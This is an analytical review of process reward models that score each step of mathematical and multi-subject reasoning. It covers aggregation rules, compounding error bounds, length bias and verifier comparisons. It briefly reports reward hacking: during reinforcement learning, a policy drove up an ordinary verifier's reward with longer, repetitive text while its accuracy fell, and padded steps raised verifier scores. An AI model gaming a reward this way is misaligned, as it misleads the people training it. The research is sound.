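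*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last step's score worked significantly better than the product or minimum of the step scores for verifiers trained on how often sampled continuations reached the right answer. The product and minimum worked better for verifiers trained on human labels or on a language model's judgements of each step. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported a similar pattern, with the last step's score doing poorly for verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels.

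The choice of scoring rule doesn't always matter. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product in best-of-8 selection, using a verifier trained without step labels. With solutions from three small models, the average difference was at most one percentage point. A rule that makes little difference on ordinary benchmarks can still give poor results when candidate traces differ greatly in length.

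### Random error and constant bias

We can measure how fast errors grow under the product using the log-error, which is the natural logarithm of the verifier's score minus the natural logarithm of the true probability that the trace is correct. A log-error of −1 means that the score is about 37% of the true probability.

Write the log-error at step $t$ as $b+\xi_t$. Here $b$ is a constant bias and $\xi_t$ is random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Adding up $T$ steps gives a total bias of $Tb$. If the random errors are independent, their variances add up to $T\sigma^2$. The expected squared log-error of the trace is therefore

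$$T^2b^2+T\sigma^2.$$

Random errors partly cancel because some scores are too high and others too low, but a constant bias does not. Suppose each score is about 1% too low, a bias of −0.01 per step, and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Steps | Squared error from bias | Squared error from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 16 | 4 |

The scoring bias is hardly noticeable next to the noise at ten steps, but it dominates the noise at 400 steps. Tests on short traces can therefore miss the error that matters most on long ones.

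The same bias shifts every trace of a given length equally, so it cancels when a verifier ranks them, but independent random error doesn't. Suppose a real mistake lowers a trace's log-score by 1, and each step again has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in log-score between a good and a bad trace, each with $T$ steps, then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2T}$. If the errors are normally distributed, the verifier ranks the good trace first about 99% of the time at ten steps, 84% at fifty and 76% at a hundred.

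When traces differ in length, the bias affects the comparison again, because a longer trace accumulates more of it. Dividing the log-score by the number of steps removes a constant per-step bias, but it also makes a single fatal error count for less in a longer trace.

### When errors come together

Independence is a convenient assumption, and often a poor one. If a verifier misunderstands the theorem that a solution relies on, it may misjudge every step that uses it. Suppose the random errors of any two steps have correlation $\rho$. Their total variance becomes

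$$T\sigma^2\left[1+(T-1)\rho\right].$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the variance at 100 steps is about eleven times what independent errors would produce. For large $T$, the variance grows with $T^2$, as the bias term does, because an error shared by a whole trace acts as a constant bias within that trace. If only neighbouring steps have correlated errors, the variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Negative correlation slows the growth because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. The formal proof of compounding has to limit this cancellation.

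Correlation has the opposite effect on pass-or-fail checks. Suppose 90% of flawless traces never trigger a false alarm, while the other 10% trigger one on a fifth of their steps. The overall rate is still 2% per step, but about 90% of flawless traces now pass at 50 steps, instead of the 36% that would pass if false alarms were independent, because most false alarms fall on traces that have already failed. This is one possible explanation for the high acceptance rates in *Beyond the First Error*. The average false-alarm rate per step isn't enough to predict how a verifier will perform on long traces.

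Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. ThinkPRM, for example, tends to reject later steps once it has rejected one. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that overconfidence can push scores towards the extremes. Scores very close to 1 cause little compounding, since fifty steps at 0.999 still multiply to about 0.95, but a single correct step scored near 0 pulls the product for the whole trace close to 0.

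Ye and colleagues looked at why their judge went wrong. They sampled ten written checks of each step and measured how uncertain the combined verdict was, using the entropy

$$-\sum_e p(e)\log p(e),$$

where $e$ is the verdict and $p(e)$ is its probability across the checks. Entropy is zero when the combined verdict is certain and highest when it is an even split. The researchers separated it into disagreement between the checks, which they read as missing knowledge, and doubt within each check, which they read as ambiguity in the labels. Disagreement between checks predicted mistakes almost as well as the total did. They conclude that most of the mistakes they could identify came from gaps in the model's knowledge, not from noisy labels. A knowledge gap seems likely to affect several steps of the same solution, although they didn't measure correlation between steps.

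Ye and colleagues' uncertainty measure could help a verifier withhold doubtful verdicts. Given one step that the judge got wrong and one that it got right, the measure gave the wrong verdict a higher uncertainty score 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the best alternative and about 50% for chance. Withholding verdicts leaves fewer chances for false alarms but more steps unchecked. Ye and colleagues tested only individual steps, so the effect on whole traces is unknown.

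### Many steps and long steps

A trace can be long because it has many steps or because its steps are long. These are different problems, but moving the paragraph breaks can turn one into the other. If a verifier gives every paragraph 0.98, the product of the scores is 0.82 for an argument in ten paragraphs and 0.67 for the same text split into twenty.

Longer wording can raise a verifier's score. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps in mathematical solutions without changing the number of steps. They either repeated the text of each step, which added no content, or had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it more verbosely. Verifiers consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3% kept their original meaning, so changes in meaning can't explain much of the effect.

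When step scores are multiplied together, even a small bias of this kind compounds. If padding raises each step's score from 0.96 to 0.98, the score of a 50-step trace rises from 0.13 to 0.36. The product also falls as the number of steps grows, so the same reasoning written as a few wordy paragraphs scores higher both because it has fewer steps and because the verifier gives longer steps higher scores.

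*CoLD* corrects the score of each step with

$$r^*=\sigma(b)\,(r-c)-\alpha\ell.$$

Here $r$ is the verifier's original score, $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens, and the constant $\alpha$ sets a direct penalty for length. A second, smaller model called the bias estimator produces $\sigma(b)$, a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of the estimator's correction. (This $b$ is the estimator's raw output, not the constant bias in the previous formula.) Zheng and colleagues train the estimator so that its output tracks length, and add random noise to its input so that it can't easily use the step's meaning. In the full version, they train the verifier at the same time and penalise any correlation between its scores and step length.

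They tested the method by choosing among sixteen solutions per question, eight original and eight lengthened, with the minimum as the aggregation rule. These are the results for solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 44.8% | 49.2% | 556 | 313 |
| GSM-Plus | 71.0% | 73.8% | 325 | 203 |

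Half of the candidates were padded on purpose, so choosing an original over its padded copy shortens the result without changing the answer. The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the drop in length, because it requires choosing a different solution.

The gains were smaller for two weaker solvers, between 0.2 and 1.9 points. The method still helped stronger solvers, raising accuracy on MATH500 from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-v3.1. A lighter version, which leaves an existing verifier unchanged and trains only the estimator, gave mixed results. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 45.0% to 49.0% for one verifier with the Llama solutions, but lowered it from 43.2% to 42.0% for another with solutions from a smaller model.

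Simply preferring short steps doesn't work as well. Some steps are long because the reasoning requires it. In the main comparison, a plain length penalty shortened the chosen solutions but left MATH500 accuracy at 44.8%. When Zheng and colleagues raised $\alpha$ in their own method from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 38.8%.

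## What does the proof of compounding error show, and what does it assume?

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared log-error of a step-wise verifier grows at least linearly with the number of steps, $T$, while that of an outcome verifier stays below a constant. The algebra is correct, but the result for outcome verifiers is nearly an assumption, and the result for step-wise verifiers depends on how the errors at different steps are related.

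### From a product to a sum

Write $f$ for the true probability that a trace is correct and $\hat f$ for the verifier's score. For step $t$, let $u_t$ be the true probability that the step is correct if all earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the verifier's estimate of it. Lee and colleagues assume that a trace can end correctly only if every earlier step was correct. The chain rule of probability then makes the true score a product, and the product rule does the same for the verifier's score:

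$$f=u_1\times u_2\times\cdots\times u_T,\qquad \hat f=\hat u_1\times\hat u_2\times\cdots\times\hat u_T.$$

Taking logarithms turns the log-error of the trace into a sum of step errors:

$$\log\hat f-\log f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=\log\hat u_t-\log u_t.$$

If a verifier gives 0.90 to a step whose true probability is 0.95, for example, that step contributes an error of about −0.05.

As in the previous section, each step error is a bias plus random error, $\delta_t=m_t+\xi_t$, but the bias $m_t$ (the average error) can now differ between steps and between traces. Lee and colleagues make two assumptions about the random part:

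- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least $\sigma^2$. They call this a variance floor.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of errors within $k$ steps of each other never falls below $-\rho$. (Here $\rho$ is a bound on covariance, not the correlation it stood for in the previous section.)

The second assumption limits how much overestimates at some steps can cancel underestimates at others. Positive covariance between step errors needs no limit because it only increases the total error.

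### The lower bound

Let $B$ be the sum of the average errors $m_t$ and $N$ the sum of the random errors $\xi_t$. For any given trace $x$, $N$ has mean zero, so the cross term drops out when we square the total:

$$\mathbb E\left[(B+N)^2\right]=\mathbb E[B^2]+\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(N\mid x)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(N\mid x)].$$

The variance of $N$ is the sum of the step variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of steps. The step variances add up to at least $T\sigma^2$. Each step has at most $k$ earlier steps close enough to be correlated with it, so at most $kT$ pairs matter, and each pair lowers the total by at most $2\rho$. This gives the lower bound for discriminative step-wise verifiers (Theorem A.2, stated informally as Theorem 4.2):

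$$\mathbb E\left[(\log\hat f-\log f)^2\right]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

Suppose the error at each step has variance $\sigma^2=0.01$, or a standard deviation of 0.1. If only neighbouring steps have correlated errors ($k=1$), with a covariance of at least −0.002, the bound is $0.006\,T$.

| Steps | Squared log-error, at least | Root-mean-square log-error, at least | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
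| 10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

At 100 steps, the score is typically too high or too low by a factor of at least 2.2. These values are illustrative, since Lee and colleagues don't estimate $\sigma^2$, $k$ or $\rho$ for any verifier. The bound is also uninformative if $2k\rho$ is as large as $\sigma^2$. In the example, this happens when neighbouring errors have a covariance of −0.005 (a correlation of −0.5).

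### Generative step-wise verifiers

A generative verifier can write a different check each time it reads the same trace. Lee and colleagues model this as extra variance of at least $\tau^2$ per step. For a single written check, the same derivation gives Theorem A.3 (informally, Theorem 4.3):

$$\mathbb E\left[(\log\hat f-\log f)^2\right]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2+\tau^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

With $\tau^2=0.004$ in the previous example, the root-mean-square error at 100 steps is at least 1, or a factor of 2.7.

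Lee and colleagues conclude that sampling makes generative step-wise verifiers strictly worse than discriminative ones. That doesn't follow, because a higher lower bound on error doesn't imply a higher error. The comparison also assumes the same $\sigma^2$ for both kinds of verifier, although writing out a check may make each step's verdict more accurate. ThinkPRM, a generative verifier, beat a discriminative step-wise verifier in several tests, which makes this plausible.

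Developers normally average the scores of several checks, and Theorem A.4 covers that case. Let $L$ be the log-score from one check, so that its score is $e^L$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For instance, if two checks score a trace at 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but averaging their logarithms corresponds to a score of only 0.3. The logarithm of the average is therefore about 0.51 higher than the average of the logarithms.

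For averages over very many checks, Lee and colleagues write this gap exactly as

$$\log\mathbb E[e^L\mid x]-\mathbb E[L\mid x]=\int_0^1(1-\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta(L\mid x)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_\theta$ is the variance after weighting each check by its score raised to the power $\theta$. They then assume that this weighting never shrinks the variance below a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of its original value. Since $1-\theta$ integrates to one half, the gap is at least $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\mathrm{Var}(L\mid x)$, and the variance grows at least linearly with $T$ as before. If $D$ is the log-error of the averaged score and $A$ is the average log-error of single checks, then

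$$D\ \ge\ A+\frac{\kappa}{2}(\sigma^2+\tau^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

The assumption about $\kappa$ is strong. If half the checks give a trace a score of about 1 and the other half give it 0.001, weighting by score almost removes the low half, and $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.004. Such splits seem likely when each check ends in a confident "Yes" or "No".

Lee and colleagues add that even a calibrated generative verifier gets worse as traces get longer. They call a verifier calibrated when $A=0$, meaning that its log-scores are right on average. More commonly, the term means that its probabilities are right on average. Suppose a trace has a true probability of 0.5 and the two checks give it 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged score is exactly right, so $D=0$, but $A$ is −0.51. If the averaged score stays exactly right for longer traces, $A$ becomes more negative, and the inequality allows an error of zero at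 any length.

When $A=0$, the averaged score is too high. But Lee and colleagues attribute the failures of step-wise verifiers mainly to false alarms, which make the score of a long correct trace too low, so Theorem A.4 doesn't formalise their explanation.

### The bound for outcome verifiers

The theorem for outcome verifiers (A.1, or informally 4.1) again splits the log-error into an average part $\bar m$ and a random part. Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of the random part never exceeds a constant $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$, whatever the length of the trace. They call the expected squared average error $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$. The result is

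$$\mathbb E\left[(\log\hat f-\log f)^2\right]\ \le\ \tau_{\text{orm}}^2+\beta_{\text{orm}}^2.$$

This is the usual split of squared error into variance and squared bias. The error is independent of length because the proof assumes that the variance doesn't grow. Nothing in the proof is specific to outcome verifiers, so the same assumption about a step-wise verifier would lead to the same conclusion. A verifier that gives one overall score could plausibly avoid adding up many small errors. But it also has to read a longer trace, with more places to miss a mistake, so its errors may grow with length for other reasons.

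The bias term must also stay bounded as $T$ grows. Averaged over a mix of short and long traces, $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$ is a single number, so it doesn't depend on $T$, but comparing verifiers at a given length requires the bias at that length. If an outcome verifier's log-score drifted steadily with length, its squared bias would grow with $T^2$, just as it does under the product rule when the bias per step is constant.

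Even if we grant both assumptions, the theorems don't tell us which verifier is better at a particular length. The step-wise verifier is certain to have the larger error only once its lower bound passes the outcome verifier's upper bound:

$$T>\frac{\tau_{\text{orm}}^2+\beta_{\text{orm}}^2}{\sigma^2-2k\rho}.$$

In the running example, if the outcome verifier's root-mean-square error is at most 1, the step-wise verifier's error must be larger after 167 steps. If the limit is 0.5, this happens after 42 steps. On shorter traces, either verifier could have the larger error.

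### Where does the random error come from?

A trained discriminative verifier gives the same trace the same score every time, and the true probability for that trace is also fixed. So the error on a given trace isn't random, and $\sigma^2$ must be zero. All of the verifier's error is then in $B$, which the proof discards, so the lower bound falls to zero. The appendix doesn't name a source of randomness that would avoid this.

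Randomness could come from training. Two verifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds will score a step differently, and $\sigma^2$ would measure how much their scores differ. The theorem would then describe a verifier picked at random from many training runs. Lee and colleagues trained most of their verifiers five times, which would allow a rough estimate of that variation.

Another way to fix the proof is to treat the trace as random and ask how much the log-error varies among traces of the same length. The derivation still holds if the errors at different steps satisfy the same limits across traces. Errors shared by a whole trace would violate the assumption that distant errors are uncorrelated, but positive correlation only strengthens the lower bound.

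The problem is less serious for a generative verifier, because sampling makes its scores random. But once the verifier is trained and the trace is fixed, sampling is the only source of randomness, so the separate $\sigma^2$ in Theorem A.3 still needs an explanation.

### Traces that recover

Some traces recover from an early error, which contradicts the assumption that a correct ending requires correct earlier steps. The lower bound doesn't need this assumption. For a given trace, $\log f$ is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number doesn't change the variance of $\log\hat f$. The bound therefore holds even if the true score isn't a product of step probabilities, and it describes only how widely the verifier's scores scatter, not how far they are from the true score. The argument fails if we treat the trace as random, because the true score then varies too.

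If the solver can recover from mistakes, a verifier's score for the whole trace can be wrong even when its estimate for every step is right, and the bound does not include this error. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, given that the earlier steps are right. A verifier that estimates these chances perfectly gives the trace a score of 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If the solver repairs half of the traces that go wrong, the true chance of a right answer is about 0.68, so the score is too low by almost half.

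### A conflict in the clipping assumption

A finished mathematical solution is either right or wrong, so its true probability of being correct is arguably 1 or 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Lee and colleagues avoid this infinite value by choosing a small number $\varsigma$ and clipping every probability inside a logarithm to between $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$.

Clipping creates a problem on long traces that Lee and colleagues don't discuss, but a short calculation brings it out. If no step probability can exceed $1-\varsigma$, the true score can't exceed $(1-\varsigma)^T$, which falls towards zero as the trace gets longer. The outcome verifier's score can't fall below $\varsigma$. The two limits conflict once

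$$(1-\varsigma)^T<\varsigma,\qquad\text{or}\qquad T>\frac{\log\varsigma}{\log(1-\varsigma)}.$$

At $\varsigma=0.01$ this happens beyond about 458 steps, where even a flawless trace would have a "true" score of only 1%. The outcome verifier must overestimate the score of any longer trace. At 1,000 steps its log-error is at least 5.4, an overestimate by a factor of more than 200. This error keeps growing in proportion to $T$, so the squared error grows with $T^2$, which contradicts the constant bound for outcome verifiers.

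Clipping the true score itself to at least $\varsigma$ would remove this contradiction but create another, because on long traces the true score could no longer equal the product of the step probabilities.

How much this matters depends on $\varsigma$, which the proof does not specify. A value of 0.01 causes no conflict even at 162 steps, the length of the longest traces in Lee and colleagues' multi-subject test, but 0.05 causes one from 59 steps onward. The conflict is easy to avoid by letting a step's true probability be exactly 1, though the outcome bound would still need the true score not to fall far below the lowest score the verifier can give.

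### Log-error and choosing the right answer

Best-of-N selection depends only on which trace gets the highest score, and log-error predicts that poorly. For example, a verifier that always outputs the square of the true probability gives 0.64 to a trace with a true probability of 0.8, and 0.25 to one with 0.5. Its log-error grows without limit as true probabilities fall on longer traces, but it still ranks every set of traces in the correct order.

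Conversely, an outcome verifier that gives every trace a score of 0.5 satisfies the theorem for outcome verifiers, even though it doesn't distinguish good traces from bad ones. Its scores have no variance, and its squared log-error is bounded as long as the true probabilities don't approach zero.

The proof uses the product rule, but Lee and colleagues' main experiments use the minimum step score for discriminative step-wise verifiers and the probability of a final "Yes" for generative ones. The logarithm of a minimum isn't a sum of step errors, so the proof doesn't apply to the minimum.

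When a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, the log-error can grow faster. If every step has a true probability of 0.98 and the verifier scores each one perfectly, the minimum stays at 0.98 while the true score of a 100-step trace is 0.13. The log-error is about 2, and it doubles when the trace doubles in length. But when Lee and colleagues used the two rules to pick the best of sixteen traces, the results differed by less than half a percentage point with traces from each of five models. Growth in log-error therefore doesn't seem to be a good measure of what limits these verifiers in practice.

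Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which step-wise verifiers did worse as traces got longer. These experiments measured F1 and answer accuracy, so they support the advice to prefer outcome verifiers on long traces more directly than the theorems do.

### A step-wise verifier tied to the outcome

One response to compounding error is to keep the step scores but train their product to match the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) do this with Conditional Reward Modeling in *Linking Process to Outcome*. The first version of their paper (2025) came out shortly before Lee and colleagues' theorems, so it addresses the problem but was not written in response to the proof.

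The method looks for the first step at which a trace enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the correct answer. Call that step $z$. At each step $t$ the verifier estimates

$$h(t)=\Pr(z=t\mid z\ge t),$$

the chance that the trace goes wrong now if it hasn't already. Multiplying the chances of not going wrong gives the probability that the trace is still sound after step $t$:

$$S(t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(j)\bigr).$$

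The score of a finished trace is $S(T)$. This is the product rule again, with $1-h(t)$ in the place of $\hat u_t$, so the formula alone offers no protection against the theorem. Any protection has to come from training, which uses three losses:

- **Right answer:** $-\log S(T)$, which rewards a high score for the whole trace.
- **Wrong answer:** $-\log\bigl(1-S(T)\bigr)$, which rewards a low score for the whole trace.
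- **First error, also for wrong answers:** $-\log\bigl[h(z)\prod_{t<z}(1-h(t))\bigr]$, which rewards finding the step where the trace went wrong.

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the first and third losses reduce to the ordinary step loss from the opening section, summed over the steps instead of averaged. Only the second loss links the steps, and it contributes little once the verifier has found the error. For a wrong ten-step trace with $h=0.05$ at every step, the second loss is 0.91, and it falls to 0.07 if the verifier raises $h$ to 0.9 at the faulty step.

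The definition of a wrong state handles recovered traces better than the first-error convention does. If the final answer is right, the trace is treated in training as never having entered a wrong state, even if the solver made a mistake and later fixed it. But a trace that reaches the right answer by luck is treated the same way.

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on Math-Shepherd's automatically labelled solutions and compared it with other verifiers trained on the same data. These are results on the 500 problems of MATH500:

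| Test | Verifier's base model | Outcome verifier | Ordinary step-wise verifier | Conditional Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Best of 128 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Best of 128 | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| Beam search, 100 candidates | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.7% | 60.1% | 64.1% |
| Beam search, 100 candidates | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 39.5% | 41.0% |

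The method usually scored higher, but not always. On GSM-Plus, an easier set of problems, the ordinary step-wise verifier scored slightly higher with the Llama base model at 128 samples (68.9% against 68.5%). Also, a two-point lead on MATH500 is a difference of only ten problems.

Zhang and colleagues also pooled solutions to different problems and checked whether the correct ones ranked near the top. This test is closer to what log-error measures, because the scores must be comparable across problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.850 on GSM-Plus and 0.801 on MATH500, against 0.845 and 0.781 for the ordinary step-wise verifier.

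The biggest differences came in reinforcement learning without an answer key. Each step's reward was $\log(1-h(t))$, which is never positive, so padding a solution can't raise its total reward. The trained model solved 77.8% of MATH500, compared with 71.6% when the ordinary step-wise verifier supplied the rewards and 76.2% when the answer key did. With the ordinary verifier, the reward kept rising while the model's text grew longer and more repetitive and its accuracy fell. On the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 questions, the model trained with the new rewards got 13 right, compared with three for the ordinary verifier and five when the rewards were logarithms of the ordinary verifier's scores.

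### What caused the improvement?

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of linking steps to the outcome. In best-of-N selection, Conditional Reward Modeling used the product rule, while the ordinary step-wise verifier used the minimum. The earlier evidence suggests that, with automatic labels, the last step's score works better than the minimum. Part of Conditional Reward Modeling's lead could therefore come from the baseline's weak aggregation rule.

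Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier without the first-error loss, training a product of step scores on outcomes alone. Accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight samples to 38.2% with 128, below majority voting (44.8%) and well below an ordinary outcome verifier (49.2%). When they applied the first-error loss to 10% of the available data, accuracy at 128 samples rose to 47.6%, and with half the data it reached 55.0%. So the verifier still depended heavily on step labels. Every version included the wrong-answer loss, so the tests don't show how much the link to the outcome added.

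They also tried the method on five non-mathematical or partly mathematical subjects, using the multi-subject training data from *VersaPRM*. With 64 samples, it beat the ordinary step-wise verifier in all five, by 2.0 to 6.1 points. But the test included no outcome verifier, and they didn't break the results down by trace length, so it can't show whether the method solves the problem Lee and colleagues describe.

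### Could step errors cancel?

A verifier can multiply step scores without compounding their errors. For example, it might estimate, after each step, the probability $V_t$ that the reasoning so far is sound, and score each step by the ratio $V_t/V_{t-1}$, with $V_0=1$. The product of these ratios is the last estimate, $V_T$, because the other terms cancel. If the log-error of $V_t$ is $\eta_t$, the log-error of a step score is $\eta_t-\eta_{t-1}$, and these errors sum to $\eta_T$. The total grows with length only if the last estimate is less accurate for longer chains.

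This example fits the theorem's algebra and shows why the bound needs a limit on cancellation. If the errors $\eta_t$ are independent with variance $s^2$, each step error after the first has variance $2s^2$, and neighbouring step errors have covariance $-s^2$. With $k=1$, the quantity $\sigma^2-2k\rho$ is then $2s^2-2s^2=0$, and the lower bound disappears. (The ratio of two noisy estimates can exceed 1, so it isn't always a valid probability, but this doesn't affect the cancellation.)

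Weak cancellation spread across a whole trace could have the same effect. If every pair of errors in a 100-step trace had a correlation of −0.01, the variance of their sum would be 1% of what it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation that small would be hard to notice between any two steps. Lee and colleagues rule out this kind of cancellation by assuming that distant errors are uncorrelated.

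The wrong-answer loss in Conditional Reward Modeling might produce such cancellation. When a wrong trace scores too high, this loss pushes down the scores of all its steps, and the push is stronger when the total is higher. A step score can therefore end up lower because the others are too high. The right-answer loss doesn't have this effect because it splits into a separate term for each step. Joint training could therefore break the theorem's assumptions, but it isn't guaranteed to.

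Researchers could settle this without knowing the true probabilities by training each kind of verifier with many random seeds, having the copies score the same traces, and measuring how the variance of their log-scores grows with length. For a step-wise verifier, the variance should grow at least linearly if step errors barely cancel, and more slowly if joint training makes them cancel. The results for outcome verifiers would check the assumption that their variance stays bounded. Neither group reports such a test.

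## What did a comparison across fourteen subjects find?

Lee and colleagues trained all four kinds of verifier under the same conditions, first in mathematics and then in fourteen subjects ranging from law to engineering. In mathematics, the discriminative verifier trained on step labels did better than the one trained on outcome labels, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across the fourteen subjects, the two discriminative verifiers roughly tied, and a generative outcome verifier performed best.

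### How the comparison worked

Earlier studies rarely built competing verifiers on the same base model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all four kinds of verifier from the same base models, mostly small ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

The mathematics experiments used PRM800K. The experiments in other subjects used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options, and the traces that Zeng and colleagues had prepared for it. To make these traces, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 84,098 solutions to 5,750 training questions. They then gave the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the correct answers and had it look for the first bad step in each solution.

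The generative verifiers were also trained on written checks. QwQ-32B wrote four for each trace, and Lee and colleagues filtered them with a procedure they call consensus filtering, which is much like the one Khalifa and colleagues used. They kept a check for the outcome verifier if it reached the right final verdict, and a check for the step-wise verifier if it matched every step label up to the first wrong step.

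The two halves of the study differ in more than subject:

| | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source of step labels | People | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| A trace's outcome label is "correct" if | every step is correct | the final answer matches the key |
| Size of the verifier's base model | 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | 8 or 14 billion parameters |
| Training checks, generative outcome verifier | 34,286 | 171,780 |
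| Training checks, generative step-wise verifier | 35,666 | 94,156 |

If the ranking of verifiers changes between the columns, the subject matter is therefore only one possible reason. As the second row shows, the outcome verifiers on MMLU-Pro learned to predict whether the final answer is right, which is exactly what the test measures, while the step-wise verifiers learned to predict another model's label for each step.

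### Mathematics

In one test, each verifier judged whether ProcessBench traces reached the right answer, using a threshold of 0.5. Of the two discriminative verifiers, the step-wise one had a higher F1 overall than the outcome one, but scored slightly lower on the two hardest problem sets with the larger base model.

The other test was best-of-16 selection on GSM8K and MATH, with solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The discriminative step-wise verifier again beat the discriminative outcome verifier, which did worse than majority voting when built on the smaller base model. Both generative verifiers did better than either discriminative one.

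Of the two generative verifiers, the outcome version did slightly better in best-of-16 selection. It also usually had the higher F1 on ProcessBench, with a wider lead on the harder problems. So the advantage of step labels disappeared once the verifiers wrote out their checks, even though humans had labeled the steps and the problems were mathematical. Noisy labels and unfamiliar subjects therefore can't fully explain why the generative outcome verifier later did better on MMLU-Pro.

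### Results on MMLU-Pro

The MMLU-Pro test has 2,063 questions. Lee and colleagues had five models write solutions to them, although the verifiers had trained only on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best-of-16 results for verifiers built on the 14-billion-parameter base model, averaged over five training runs:

| Solver | Majority voting | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative step-wise | Generative outcome | Generative step-wise |
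|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The generative outcome verifier scored highest with every solver, beating the runner-up by 2.0 to 4.5 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, its lead equals about 92 questions. Lee and colleagues report that it did not do notably worse than the others in any subject.

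The two discriminative verifiers were never more than a point apart, and neither was consistently ahead. In a second set of figures for the Llama-3.1-8B solutions, both are at 64.9%.

Lee and colleagues are too harsh in saying that the generative step-wise verifier "is not competitive". It beat majority voting with all five solvers, and it beat both discriminative verifiers with two of them, gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-70B. It came last among the verifiers with the other three.

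Its ranking depended on the number of solutions to choose from. With two solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, it was the worst verifier, at 69.2% against 70.2% for the discriminative outcome verifier. It was ahead with eight solutions and led by 1.6 points with sixteen. A verifier that rejects most traces would produce this pattern, because it has little basis for choosing between two candidates when it rejects both, but a larger sample is more likely to include a good trace that passes. Nobody has checked whether this is the reason.

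A different aggregation rule would not have rescued the discriminative step-wise verifier. For SmolLM3-3B, as noted earlier, the four rules spanned 2.5 points. They were closer together for the other solvers:

| Solver | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 61.3% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
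| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

The overall pattern also held with an 8-billion-parameter base model from the same family and with Qwen3-8B, which was not trained to imitate R1. Lee and colleagues also tried other training settings for the step-wise verifiers. The best settings improved the discriminative verifier by 0.5 points and the generative one by 0.3, so poor tuning seems unlikely to explain the pattern, although they tried few settings.

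Generative verifiers, which write out their checks, are much slower than discriminative ones. A discriminative verifier took 0.0005 seconds per trace, while the generative outcome verifier took 0.0571 seconds, or 114 times as long. The generative step-wise verifier took a little over half as long as the generative outcome verifier because it stops at the first mistake. With eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the generative outcome verifier reached 67.8%, higher than either discriminative verifier reached with sixteen.

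### Science, medicine and law

Lee and colleagues tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on three other benchmarks. The generative outcome verifier was again the best on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative outcome verifier led the generative step-wise one with solutions from SmolLM3-3B, but the two performed about equally with solutions from gemma-2-9b.

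The medical and legal results come from those two solvers only. Lee and colleagues left out the other three because those solvers' answers were very poor, even compared with random guessing.

The generative verifiers may have done well here because they need less training data in each subject. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each MMLU-Pro subject, both discriminative kinds got much worse, the outcome verifier slightly more so than the step-wise one. The generative verifiers got only a little worse and sometimes improved. Some subjects had very few training questions, with 81 in history and 110 in computer science. A generative verifier can use its base model's existing knowledge of a subject when it writes a check, so it needs fewer labelled solutions.

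### Did longer traces cause the problem?

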